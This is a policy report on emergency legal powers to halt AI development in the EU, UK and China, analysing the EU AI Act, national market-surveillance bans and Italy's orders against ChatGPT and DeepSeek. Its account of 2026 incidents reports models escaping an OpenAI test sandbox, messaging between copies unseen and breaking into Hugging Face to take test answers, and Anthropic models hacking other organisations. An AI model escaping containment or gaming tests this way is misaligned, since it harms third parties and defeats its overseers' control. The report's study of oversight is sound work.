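# Emergency authority to halt AI development in the EU, the UK and China

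## What a halt order must do, and whom it can reach

A halt order is a binding instruction from a public authority to stop training, running or supplying an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Authorities in the European Union, the United Kingdom and China would have to base such an order on a mix of AI rules, product-safety law, emergency powers, investment screening and, in China, the Communist Party's hold over companies. The most likely target is a frontier project, an effort to build or run one of the most capable models of its time. Most companies with such projects are American, so the order's effect would depend largely on what a government can do to a firm whose managers and computers are in another country.

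### How a model is made and used

A large AI model consists mainly of numbers called weights. During a training run, thousands of specialised chips adjust these weights over weeks or months, first using huge quantities of text and other data, and later using tasks where a scoring program rewards success. This later stage is called reinforcement learning. Engineers measure the size of a run by its total number of arithmetic operations, and the EU AI Act uses a threshold on this number to identify the most powerful models.

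Developers save copies of a model's weights during training, and these copies fit on ordinary storage drives. If the machines stop, training can resume from the last copy, on the same chips or on others elsewhere. An order that only shuts down the computers therefore interrupts a project without ending it. To end the project, the order must also cover the saved weights.

A company may use a model itself before releasing it, or without ever releasing it, which is called internal deployment. Staff test the model, have it write code or set it to work on research. When they release a model, most leading American developers keep the weights on servers and sell access over the internet, so they can withdraw it later. Others, including many Chinese developers, publish the weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

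A state could step in at several points. The developer is the most useful, because its managers can stop a run, close the service and say where the copies are. The data centre is the next most useful. *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, a lawyers' guide for businesses published by the British industry group NEPIC, describes disconnecting users from a data centre, or shutting the centre down, as the simplest way to cut off an AI system, since third-party data centres host nearly all of them. Software on a customer's own device is harder to stop, because it must be able to receive a shutdown command, and the customer may have disabled that route. Cutting the power supply is cruder. It can also cut off other tenants of the building, backup generators may delay the shutdown, and the saved weights survive.

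A government could also bar staff from the work, or forbid or block the sale of access to the model. A ban on sales can be quick, but the developer may go on training the model and using it internally.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Two events in the summer of 2026 made this a practical question. On 9 June the American developer Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one underlying model. Fable went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. By 12 June both versions were offline worldwide.

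Accounts differ on who was responsible for the shutdown. NEPIC's guide says the US government forced Anthropic to turn the models off, while Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) says export controls "ultimately led" the company to take them down. The government's letter resolves most of this difference. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, wrote that Anthropic needed a licence to supply either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement did not cover American users, but it did cover foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, as the company noted the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company took the models down for Americans too because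 the order took effect at once and it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

The government's later statements fit that account. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee in July that the letter rested on "our evaluation of the risks", as S&P Global (2026) reported. By then, Lutnick had announced that the controls were being lifted, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. So the US government did compel the withdrawal, although it legally required only the exclusion of foreigners. Anthropic shut out everyone because it could not otherwise comply. The wider result suited officials, who had spent hours that Friday trying to persuade the company to pull the latest model voluntarily, as Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported.

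### The escape from OpenAI's test environment

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills with some safeguards turned off. Nobody had told the models to attack another company, but they went looking for the test answers, reached the open internet and took solutions from Hugging Face's production database.

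The stage at which this happened matters most for a halt order. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. A power over sales would have had no effect, because there was no product to recall and no customer to cut off. The trouble also began before the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first unauthorised message between copies of the model to 12 May, during a training run. An internal team saw some of this behaviour, and some forbidden internet access, in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand what it meant. Testing resumed, and an alert on 19 July finally exposed the activity.

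OpenAI then voluntarily took roughly the steps a halt order would require. It stopped the evaluation runs, deactivated the prototype, encrypted and quarantined the weights, and delayed its main reinforcement-learning runs.

Ten days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said that its own models had hacked into three other organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026). European Commission officials said the same day that they were in talks with both companies (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). In Britain, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked ministers in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough. Labour MP Alex Sobel cited the incident when urging the House of Lords to take up a UK shutdown power (PoliticsHome, *Britain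 should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*).

### The parts of an order

Any halt order has seven parts: a trigger, a decision-maker, an addressee, the act ordered, a sanction, a duration and a route to review. Lutnick's letter is a useful example, though it was issued under American law, because it is easy to see which parts it has and which it lacks.

The trigger is the fact or risk that must exist before the authority may act. Lutnick invoked the danger that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The evidence was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a "jailbreak", a way round Fable's safeguards. Its seriousness remains in dispute. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David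 Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, described it as making a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic tested several weaker models and found they could identify the same software flaws. A trigger that requires only a risk lets an authority act before anyone has resolved such a dispute, which helps in an emergency but can easily lead to mistakes.

How quickly an order can be issued depends partly on who must approve it. The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company that it now needs an export licence. Kessler testified that such a notice does not need the formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that ordinary licence applications require.

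The addressee is whoever the order binds, which here was only Anthropic. Customers who used Fable through Amazon, Google or Microsoft also lost access, because Anthropic had withdrawn the model at the source. An order addressed to one cloud company would have left the others free to keep offering it.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things a government might try to control: the weights, the dangerous content a model produces, and any access to the running model. Export law fits the weights best. But the weights stay on the developer's servers when a customer uses the model, so controlling them would not affect ordinary users but would restrict foreign employees, possibly including the researchers needed to fix the problem. Lutnick chose to restrict access. A halt order aimed at development would have to tell the developer to stop a training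 run, which none of these three controls does.

The order carried "prompt criminal and civil penalties" and applied "until further notice". It was weakest on review. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Representative Liccardo's office, four members of the House of Representatives asked what criteria would govern lifting the order. Five senators wrote in August to ask about notice, the chance to submit technical evidence, deadlines and appeal (Senator Gillibrand's office, 2026). A legal-technology company had already sued on 23 June, arguing that access over the internet is not an export. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, called the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain". The government withdrew the controls a week after the suit began.

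Governments can also get a company to restrict a model without issuing an order. On 26 June OpenAI limited public access to its new GPT-5.6 after discussions with the US administration, according to Senator Gillibrand's office. Such pressure may work faster than law, but it works only if the company chooses to comply, and it gives a court little to review.

### Measuring speed

Four intervals show how fast an emergency power works. The times that Axios and Anthropic gave for the June episode provide a figure for each.

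| Interval | What it measures | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Warning to decision | From the authority learning of a danger to its resolving to act | Thursday evening to 1 p.m. on Friday: less than a day |
| Decision to order in force | From that resolve to a binding instruction | 1 p.m. to 5:21 p.m.: a little over four hours |
| Order to compliance | From the instruction to the activity stopping | 5:21 p.m. to about 10 p.m.: under five hours |
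| Survival | From the order taking effect to its lapse, withdrawal or defeat in court | 12 to 30 June: eighteen days |

The boundary between the top two rows is approximate. Officials had evidently decided by 1 p.m., when they telephoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down, but the demand had no legal form until the letter arrived. The figures also make the process look a little faster than it was, because officials already had export controls in mind. Axios reported that they had threatened Anthropic with them a couple of weeks earlier over a different matter.

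Compliance was quick because Anthropic ran the service centrally and chose to obey. A training run could stop just as quickly, but an authority would find it harder to confirm that the run had not resumed elsewhere. Technical preparation may speed up compliance. OpenAI has told two members of Congress that it is building automated shutdown capabilities, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026).

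The order lasted eighteen days, but Lutnick relaxed it before it ended. On 26 June he cleared Mythos 5 for a list of named organisations, citing "significant progress" in talks with the company, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. By the end of the month, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and had offered the government earlier access to future models. Eighteen days was long enough to get a repair from the company, but it is short compared with a training run that lasts months.

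The four intervals do not include the time it takes to discover and disclose an incident. In OpenAI's case, 68 days passed between the first unauthorised message in May and the alert in July, and OpenAI made its part public two days later. A government that relied on public disclosure would have begun responding ten weeks late, after the intrusion had ended. For models that never reach a customer, a duty to report incidents could matter more than how quickly an official can sign a halt order.

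### Three test cases

Geography determines how many of the five points a government can use. Three test cases cover the main possibilities.

In case 1, a developer based in the territory trains its model there. The company, its managers, the machines and the electricity supply are all subject to local law, so the question is whether any statute gives the authority a suitable power.

In case 2, a foreign developer rents computing in the territory. The government can order the data-centre operator to switch the machines off, but it has much less power over the developer. The developer may keep a copy of the weights in its own country, so a run that stops in Ireland could resume in Texas once the company finds enough available chips.

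In case 3, a foreign developer only sells access. An order can end local sales, but training continues abroad, and so does any danger that does not depend on local customers. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face can happen without any sale in the country where the victim's servers are located. A foreign government, however, can end local access on its own. In the June withdrawal, European and British users lost access to two models because of one letter from Washington, and their own governments had no part in it.

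The EU's clearest example of case 1 is Mistral AI, which is based in Paris and has been building computing capacity near the city, though its models trail the leading American ones. OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in Dublin, and Google DeepMind has researchers in Paris. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run large data centres in several member states, which makes case 2 possible, but developers seldom disclose where they train a particular model. The safest assumption is that the most capable systems Europeans use fall under case 3.

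A halt order would be awkward to apply in Britain. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company, Alphabet, is Californian and has data centres in many countries. If DeepMind trains a model on machines abroad, UK ministers can reach its managers and researchers but not the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic also employ people in London, and the country has commercial data centres that a foreign developer could rent. According to NEPIC's guide, Britain has very few providers of large general models, and the government-backed effort to create more is expected to take years.

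China mostly falls under case 1. DeepSeek and Alibaba are based in Hangzhou, Moonshot AI and ByteDance in Beijing, and Tencent in Shenzhen, and all have staff and computing in the country. Case 3 hardly applies there to the leading American models, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer theirs in mainland China.

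## The European Commission's powers over general-purpose AI models

The EU's AI Act is a product-safety law that was passed in 2024 and has taken effect in stages. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. The heaviest duties concern systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable of these models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its provider, the company that supplies it, must then test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure, according to an overview by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

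Under Article 88, only the European Commission can enforce this chapter, and it does so through its AI Office. National regulators may ask the Commission to act but cannot use these powers themselves. The powers cover any provider that has placed a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. Lawyers disagree about how far the powers extend to a model that nobody has supplied yet.

The powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties they enforce. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor. This year's amendments to the Act did not change either date. The later deadline is little help to a frontier project, because the most capable models now on sale were released after 2 August 2025.

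### From an alert to an evaluation

The European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts to a scientific panel, which can start the process by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert". Under Article 90, the panel must have reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level, and it must set out the facts and its reasoning. More than half the members must agree, under Article 18 of the panel's 2025 rules. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, the only fixed deadline for the regulator in the process. The office can also start the process without an alert, after its own monitoring or a complaint from a company that builds on the model.

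Before making any formal request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. Since 2025, it has also held less formal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls these "a first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where these dialogues are not enough.

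The Commission's mildest formal power is to request documents and information under Article 91. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, and it sets the deadline. A provider that gives false or incomplete answers risks a fine. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, a provider that does not reply faces a fine only after the Commission sends another request.

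Under Article 92, the AI Office can also evaluate the model itself, either because the documents were not enough to judge whether the provider complies or to investigate a systemic risk. In an emergency the office would choose the second ground, because it does not require requesting documents first. The office must consult the AI Board, which consists of representatives of the member states, but does not need its consent. The Board met on 18 November and expects to meet again in early March (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*), so an urgent consultation would have to take place between meetings.

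The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedures. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can demand the model's weights, its source code and access to the computers that host it, up to the level of access the provider's own employees have. It can make the provider switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are testing. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel as evaluators without advertising for candidates.

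### What the Commission can request under Article 93

Article 93 is the Act's closest equivalent to a halt order for a general-purpose model. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request that a provider comply with its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The conditions differ between these measures.

The Commission can request compliance only with Articles 53 and 54, which deal mainly with documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative. The compliance clause omits Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. The Commission can request risk mitigation only after its evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level. Restriction, withdrawal and recall are much more drastic, but Article 93 requires only that requesting them be "necessary and appropriate".

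On a literal reading, then, the Commission could request a withdrawal without having tested the model. This would be risky, because EU measures must be proportionate, meaning they must suit their aim and go no further than needed. A provider would ask why the Commission had skipped the milder remedy. A court would probably expect evidence that the model is dangerous and that lesser fixes have failed, and an evaluation is the obvious way to get it. The loose wording is most useful when the evidence already exists, for instance because the provider has admitted the problem.

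The market-based measures also differ in reach. A restriction could limit a model to vetted customers, much as the US government did with Mythos 5 in late June. A withdrawal ends supply, while a recall takes the model back from those who already have it, though a recall can do little once the weights are public. All three apply only to the EU market, so an American provider could comply fully and continue as before in the United States.

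Under Article 93, the Commission can request measures from a provider, but the article does not expressly require the provider to comply. However, under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with such a request. Providers also have a general duty to cooperate with the Commission under Article 53(3), which the Future of Life Institute reads as covering these requests. A provider that ignores a request therefore breaks the law. But the Commission cannot carry out the measure itself, because Articles 91 to 93 are addressed to providers and contain no power to instruct a cloud company, block a website or seize a server.

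The provider of a systemic-risk model can avoid a formal request by offering, during a structured dialogue, to take steps against the risk. The Commission may then make these commitments legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle an investigation by promising to change their conduct. In the June episode, for example, Anthropic might have offered its new filter and earlier access to future models in exchange for keeping Fable 5 on sale. If a provider breaks its commitments, the Commission can reopen the proceedings.

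### The right to be heard, and interim measures

A provider has the right to respond before the Commission acts. Article 94 gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, which requires the authority to allow at least ten working days for a response. If the matter is urgent, the authority can act first, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

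Fines take longer because the Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to answer them in up to 50 pages. The provider can also see documents in the Commission's file, and disputes over which of them contain business secrets add further rounds, each with at least a week for objections. The Commission has no deadline for finishing this process. It can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct, and each new request or other investigative step restarts the five-year period, ordinarily up to a limit of ten years.

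Neither timetable suits a fast-moving danger, and the Act's articles on general-purpose models contain no power to order interim measures. The Commission added this power in its procedural regulation. Article 5(3) allows it to order interim measures by decision, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings that could lead to a fine. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also make a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that the provider appears on first examination to have broken the Act. The rules set no minimum notice or maximum duration.

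This is the fastest power the Commission has over a general-purpose model, but it has weak points. The Commission can use it only if the model is dangerous and the provider also seems to have broken a rule. That second condition may be easy to meet when a company has plainly missed a risk it had a duty to assess, and harder when the company assessed the risk properly but reached a different judgement.

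A provider could also challenge the legal basis of an interim order. The Commission adopted the rules under clauses that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and fining proceedings. The provider could argue that a temporary sales ban is a new power, which only the EU's legislators could create. Article 101 strengthens that argument, because its list of punishable acts includes disobeying a request under Article 93 but not disobeying an interim order. To punish a provider that disobeyed an interim order, the Commission would probably have to fine it for the underlying infringement. Nobody has tested these points. The provider could ask the EU courts to suspend the order while they consider its challenge.

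### Use of the powers up to December 2026

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told Euractiv that the requests went to some developers of the most advanced models. The Commission wanted to know how these companies prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about compliance with copyright rules.

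These requests were a general check on the industry. After the summer's intrusions by models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the AI Office sent requests to both companies, as Virkkunen disclosed in October. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described these requests as the first test of enforcement. The office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarised the Euronews report. By late November the Commission had also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed.

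On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), a Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. By then, 136 days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, the Commission had used only the mildest of its formal powers against the two companies. Part of the delay is understandable, because the AI Office had no enforcement powers for the first twelve days, the intrusion was already over, and the Office's legal authority over models in testing was doubtful.

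The Commission also depends on companies to tell it about incidents. In an earlier incident in May, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The Act required OpenAI to report the incident, but it failed to do so. Brussels has acknowledged this failure, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

### A timetable for withdrawing a model

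Suppose an American company sells access in the EU to a model released in 2026. On day 0, outside researchers show that the model can break into well-defended computer networks with little help. The company disputes the danger and keeps selling access. The table gives the earliest realistic day for each step if the Commission treats the case as a priority and evaluates the model before seeking a withdrawal.

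| Step | Day | Where the time comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers report the capability | 0 | Assumption |
| Scientific panel votes for an alert | 4 | Estimate; the law sets no deadline for the panel |
| AI Office decides to act | 5 | Estimate; the law allows two weeks, until day 18 |
| AI Office opens a dialogue and requests documents | 6 | Estimate; both steps are optional |
| Commission demands access, after the AI Office consults the Board | 8 | Estimate; the law sets no minimum period |
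| Provider hands over documents and gives access | 12 | Estimate; the Commission sets both deadlines |
| Evaluation ends and the Commission announces its intention to seek a withdrawal | 26 | Estimate, allowing two weeks of testing |
| Provider's time to respond ends | 40 | Law: at least ten working days |
| Commission requests withdrawal | 42 | Estimate |
| Cooperative provider withdraws the model | 43 | Estimate |
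| Commission fines a provider that refuses | About 180 | Mostly estimate; the law guarantees 21 days to answer the findings |

Only the ten working days and the 21 days are legal minimums. Almost everything else depends on how quickly officials and the provider work, so the six weeks to a withdrawal could shrink a little or grow a lot. Two weeks is a short time to evaluate a model that its maker may have spent months testing. A provider that hands over incomplete documents or disputes the terms of access could easily add another month. The date for the fine is the least certain. Christoph notes that the Commission opened several cases under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, soon after its main duties took effect in 2023, and that none of them produced a fine in the first year.

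An interim order would be much faster. The Commission would need no alert, no consultation of the Board and no evaluation, and it could hear the provider afterwards. Its lawyers would still have to identify a likely infringement and draft a decision that could survive a challenge, so a reasonable guess is that the earliest order would come on day 5 and the provider would comply a day later. The Commission could act about as quickly by requesting withdrawal under Article 93 without an evaluation and skipping the prior hearing on grounds of urgency. The request would have a firmer legal basis in the Act, which clearly provides for a fine if the provider doesn't comply, but the Commission would have less evidence that withdrawal was necessary.

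Both routes would take longer than the day or so that the US government took in June. The Commission has never ordered a model off the market.

### Whether the powers are strong enough

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that the industry slow down so that safety research could catch up. A Commission spokesperson responded that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards, Soares reports. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the Commission's legal powers are sufficient, but wants it to give the AI Office more resources, expertise and political backing.

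There is a good case for that view on information-gathering, since a regulator that can inspect weights and hosting systems, and set its own deadlines for access, can learn a great deal about a model before deciding what to do. Enforcement is also centralised, which Christoph contrasts with EU data-protection law, where separate national authorities have acted slowly and unevenly. Most large providers want to stay in the European market, so the threat of a formal request may be enough to get them to fix a model or withdraw it temporarily.

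The most immediate weakness is a shortage of staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit responsible for using the powers had 36 people when the powers took effect. The research group Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models. Outside experts can help with an evaluation, but Christoph warns that few people are qualified to assess a frontier model. A team of 36 could probably handle one emergency by dropping other work. It would struggle with two at once, or with one emergency while OpenAI and Anthropic contest formal proceedings.

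The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is higher. The same ceiling applies to ignoring a withdrawal request, refusing access and withholding information. For Alphabet, Google's parent, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. The 3% ceiling is lower than the 4% in EU data-protection law and the 6% in the Digital Services Act.

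A provider's incentive to obey a halt depends on how the fine compares with the cost of obeying. For a provider that earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU, withdrawing its only product there for a year would cost 20% of annual sales, while the maximum fine would cost 3%. On those figures, a withdrawal lasting longer than about 55 days would cost more than a single maximum fine. Because the ceiling depends on the previous year's turnover, the fine would be even smaller relative to current sales for a company that is growing quickly. Periodic penalty payments would add up for as long as a company refused to comply, but Article 101 mentions them only in the sentence on how to set the amount and does not clearly empower the Commission to impose them.

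A provider would also want to protect its reputation, keep its European customers and avoid further fines or national measures, so open defiance by a large company seems unlikely. Partial compliance is a more realistic problem. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that providers can answer a market restriction by saying they have fixed the fault, or have shut the model down and now use another. A measure against one named model does not automatically cover its successor, and developers now replace their models every few months. To keep a dangerous capability off the market, the Commission would have to evaluate each new version or secure a binding commitment that covers future models.

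## Orders by national regulators against AI services in the EU

The AI Act treats a model and the product built on it separately. OpenAI's GPT models are general-purpose models, while ChatGPT is an AI system. Only the Commission supervises the models, but it shares responsibility for systems with national market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale and can restrict or ban them. A ban on one system does not cover the model inside it, so a developer whose chatbot was banned could still sell other businesses access to the same model.

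### How a national authority bans a system

Article 79 of the Act sets out the procedure, which has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*. An authority must first have "sufficient reason" to think that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It then evaluates whether the system complies with the Act. If the system breaks a rule, the authority requires the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, and the company must apply the correction throughout the EU. Recall includes disabling a system that customers already have, under the definition in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). For an online chatbot, that would mean switching off existing accounts.

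If the company does not act in time, the authority can impose a provisional ban in its own country. It must notify the Commission and the other member states, which may object. If nobody does, the law treats the ban as justified and the other states must restrict the system too. If anyone objects, the Commission decides whether the ban extends to the whole EU or the first state must lift it. The time limits below come from the European Commission's *Article 79* and from Article 81. They are shorter for the practices that Article 5 prohibits, such as social scoring.

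| Stage | Ordinary breach | Prohibited practice |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | No limit | No limit |
| Company's time to respond | At least 10 working days, unless urgent | Same |
| Company's time to correct the fault | At most 15 working days | Same |
| Objections by other states or the Commission | 3 months from notification | 30 days from notification |
| Commission decision, if there is an objection | 6 months from notification | 60 days from notification |

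With a full hearing and the longest correction period, a ban would come five weeks after the evaluation ended. An authority could act much faster by setting a shorter correction period and, in urgent cases, postponing the hearing. The national ban stays in force during the objection procedure, but the procedure could delay a ban in the other 26 countries by half a year.

The EU's market surveillance regulation, Regulation 2019/1020, adds some stronger powers. The version published by the European Union (2024) lets authorities inspect premises without warning and order a company to destroy a product or make it inoperable. If a product presents a serious risk and nothing else works, they can require internet companies to restrict access to a website. A national authority could therefore block a foreign chatbot if its owner ignored the authority, which the Commission cannot do under its powers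 over models. Member states may make such powers depend on a court's approval, so how quickly authorities can act will vary between countries.

The main weakness of these powers is the legal conditions for using them. A ban under Article 79 requires a breach of the AI Act, and a chatbot that is very good at hacking may not break any rule that applies to systems. Article 82 covers systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous, but only if they are "high-risk", the Act's term for AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring, or as a safety component in a product. Regulation 2019/1020 also allows action against a product that is "liable to compromise the health or safety of users". An authority might use that clause against a chatbot that encourages self-harm, but it fits poorly when the system endangers people other than its users by attacking their computers.

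### What the Digital Omnibus changed

This year's amendments to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved supervision of the best-known chatbots from national authorities to the AI Office. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Office alone supervises a system built on a general-purpose model if the same company or corporate group developed both. It also supervises any system that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini fall into the first category, and Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, falls into both. The change took effect on 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

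National authorities keep authority over products that one company builds on another's model. They also keep it over a few categories where the same company made both the model and the product, including AI in regulated products such as medical devices and AI for running critical infrastructure. For systems the AI Office supervises, a national authority that suspects a breach can only send the Office a reasoned request. The Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act.

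In exchange, the AI Office gained stronger powers over these systems than it has over models. It can order a withdrawal or recall, whereas Article 93 lets the Commission only "request" one from a model's provider. It can inspect a company's premises in the EU, with police help if necessary, and have access to a website restricted. It can also impose daily penalties, apparently of up to 5% of average daily turnover, on a company that ignores an order. In the earlier example of a provider with a fifth of its revenue in the EU, adding those penalties to a 3% fine would make obeying cheaper than refusing for a withdrawal of up to about 73 days, instead of 55. In an emergency involving ChatGPT, the AI Office might therefore do better to act against the chatbot than against the model, if it could find a breach.

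The Omnibus postponed most of the duties on AI systems, leaving regulators with fewer rules to enforce for now. Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, were due in August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for high-risk AI inside regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028. The reasons given in the amending law are late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Until the postponed rules apply, regulators can enforce little against a chatbot except the Article 5 prohibitions and the transparency rules, which require, for example, that users know they are talking to a machine. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, notes that systems already on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to mark synthetic content in a machine-readable way.

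Two new prohibitions also took effect on 2 December, covering AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. A general-purpose chatbot can fall under them if users can reliably get such material from it and its safeguards are inadequate. These prohibitions are probably the easiest ground for a quick order against a major chatbot today, but they are unrelated to the dangers that would normally prompt a halt to a frontier project.

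### Italy's order against ChatGPT

No authority is known to have banned an AI system under Article 79 of the AI Act, so the best evidence of how fast European regulators can act comes from data protection law. Article 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets an authority limit or ban a company's use of personal data, temporarily or permanently. A chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they type, so a limit on using their data can shut down the service.

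On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' conversations and payment details. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an inquiry after reading about the fault in the press, according to its final decision on the case (Garante, 2024). On 30 March its president signed an urgent order without waiting for the other board members. In the order, the Garante also complained that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training on personal data, that ChatGPT made false statements about people, and that OpenAI did not check users' ages. The order covered the data of users in Italy and took effect immediately, according to AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). OpenAI complied by blocking access from Italy, the European Audiovisual Observatory reports.

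OpenAI and the Garante then settled quickly. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) records that OpenAI offered a meeting on 3 April, that its top managers spoke to the board by video on 5 April, and that the board confirmed the president's order on 8 April. On 11 April the Garante set nine conditions and offered to suspend the order once OpenAI had met the first seven, which were due by the end of the month. The conditions included a clearer privacy notice, a way to object to the use of one's data for training, and an age check. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reported that OpenAI had made enough changes for the Garante to let ChatGPT return. The service came back on 28 April, 29 days after the order.

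The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. A Rome court suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The court ruled on a single point of jurisdiction and did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR, PPC Land (2026) reports. By the time of the fine, Ireland's data protection authority had become the lead regulator for OpenAI, according to a case summary, *OpenAI's €15M ChatGPT fine, annulled in 2026*.

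Under the GDPR, the authority in the country of a company's main EU office leads on cases that cross borders. OpenAI had no EU office in March 2023, so any national authority could act alone. It has since opened one in Dublin. Another country's authority can still take urgent measures on its own territory under Article 66, but only for up to three months. The Dublin office and the Omnibus have therefore limited both of the ways Italy might stop ChatGPT on its own. Centralised supervision allows one decision to cover 27 countries, but some of the regulators most likely to act first now have less power to act alone.

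### DeepSeek and Grok

The Garante acted even faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose chatbot was topping download charts. On 28 January 2025, the Garante asked the two firms behind the chatbot what personal data they collected and where they stored it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January, the Garante used the same power as in 2023 to bar them from processing Italian users' data, with immediate effect.

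The app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the day before, but some people in Italy could still reach the website. Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek did not negotiate a quick return. A regulator has less leverage over a company with no local office and little interest in the local market, and Italy's order depended heavily on app stores and other intermediaries for any practical effect.

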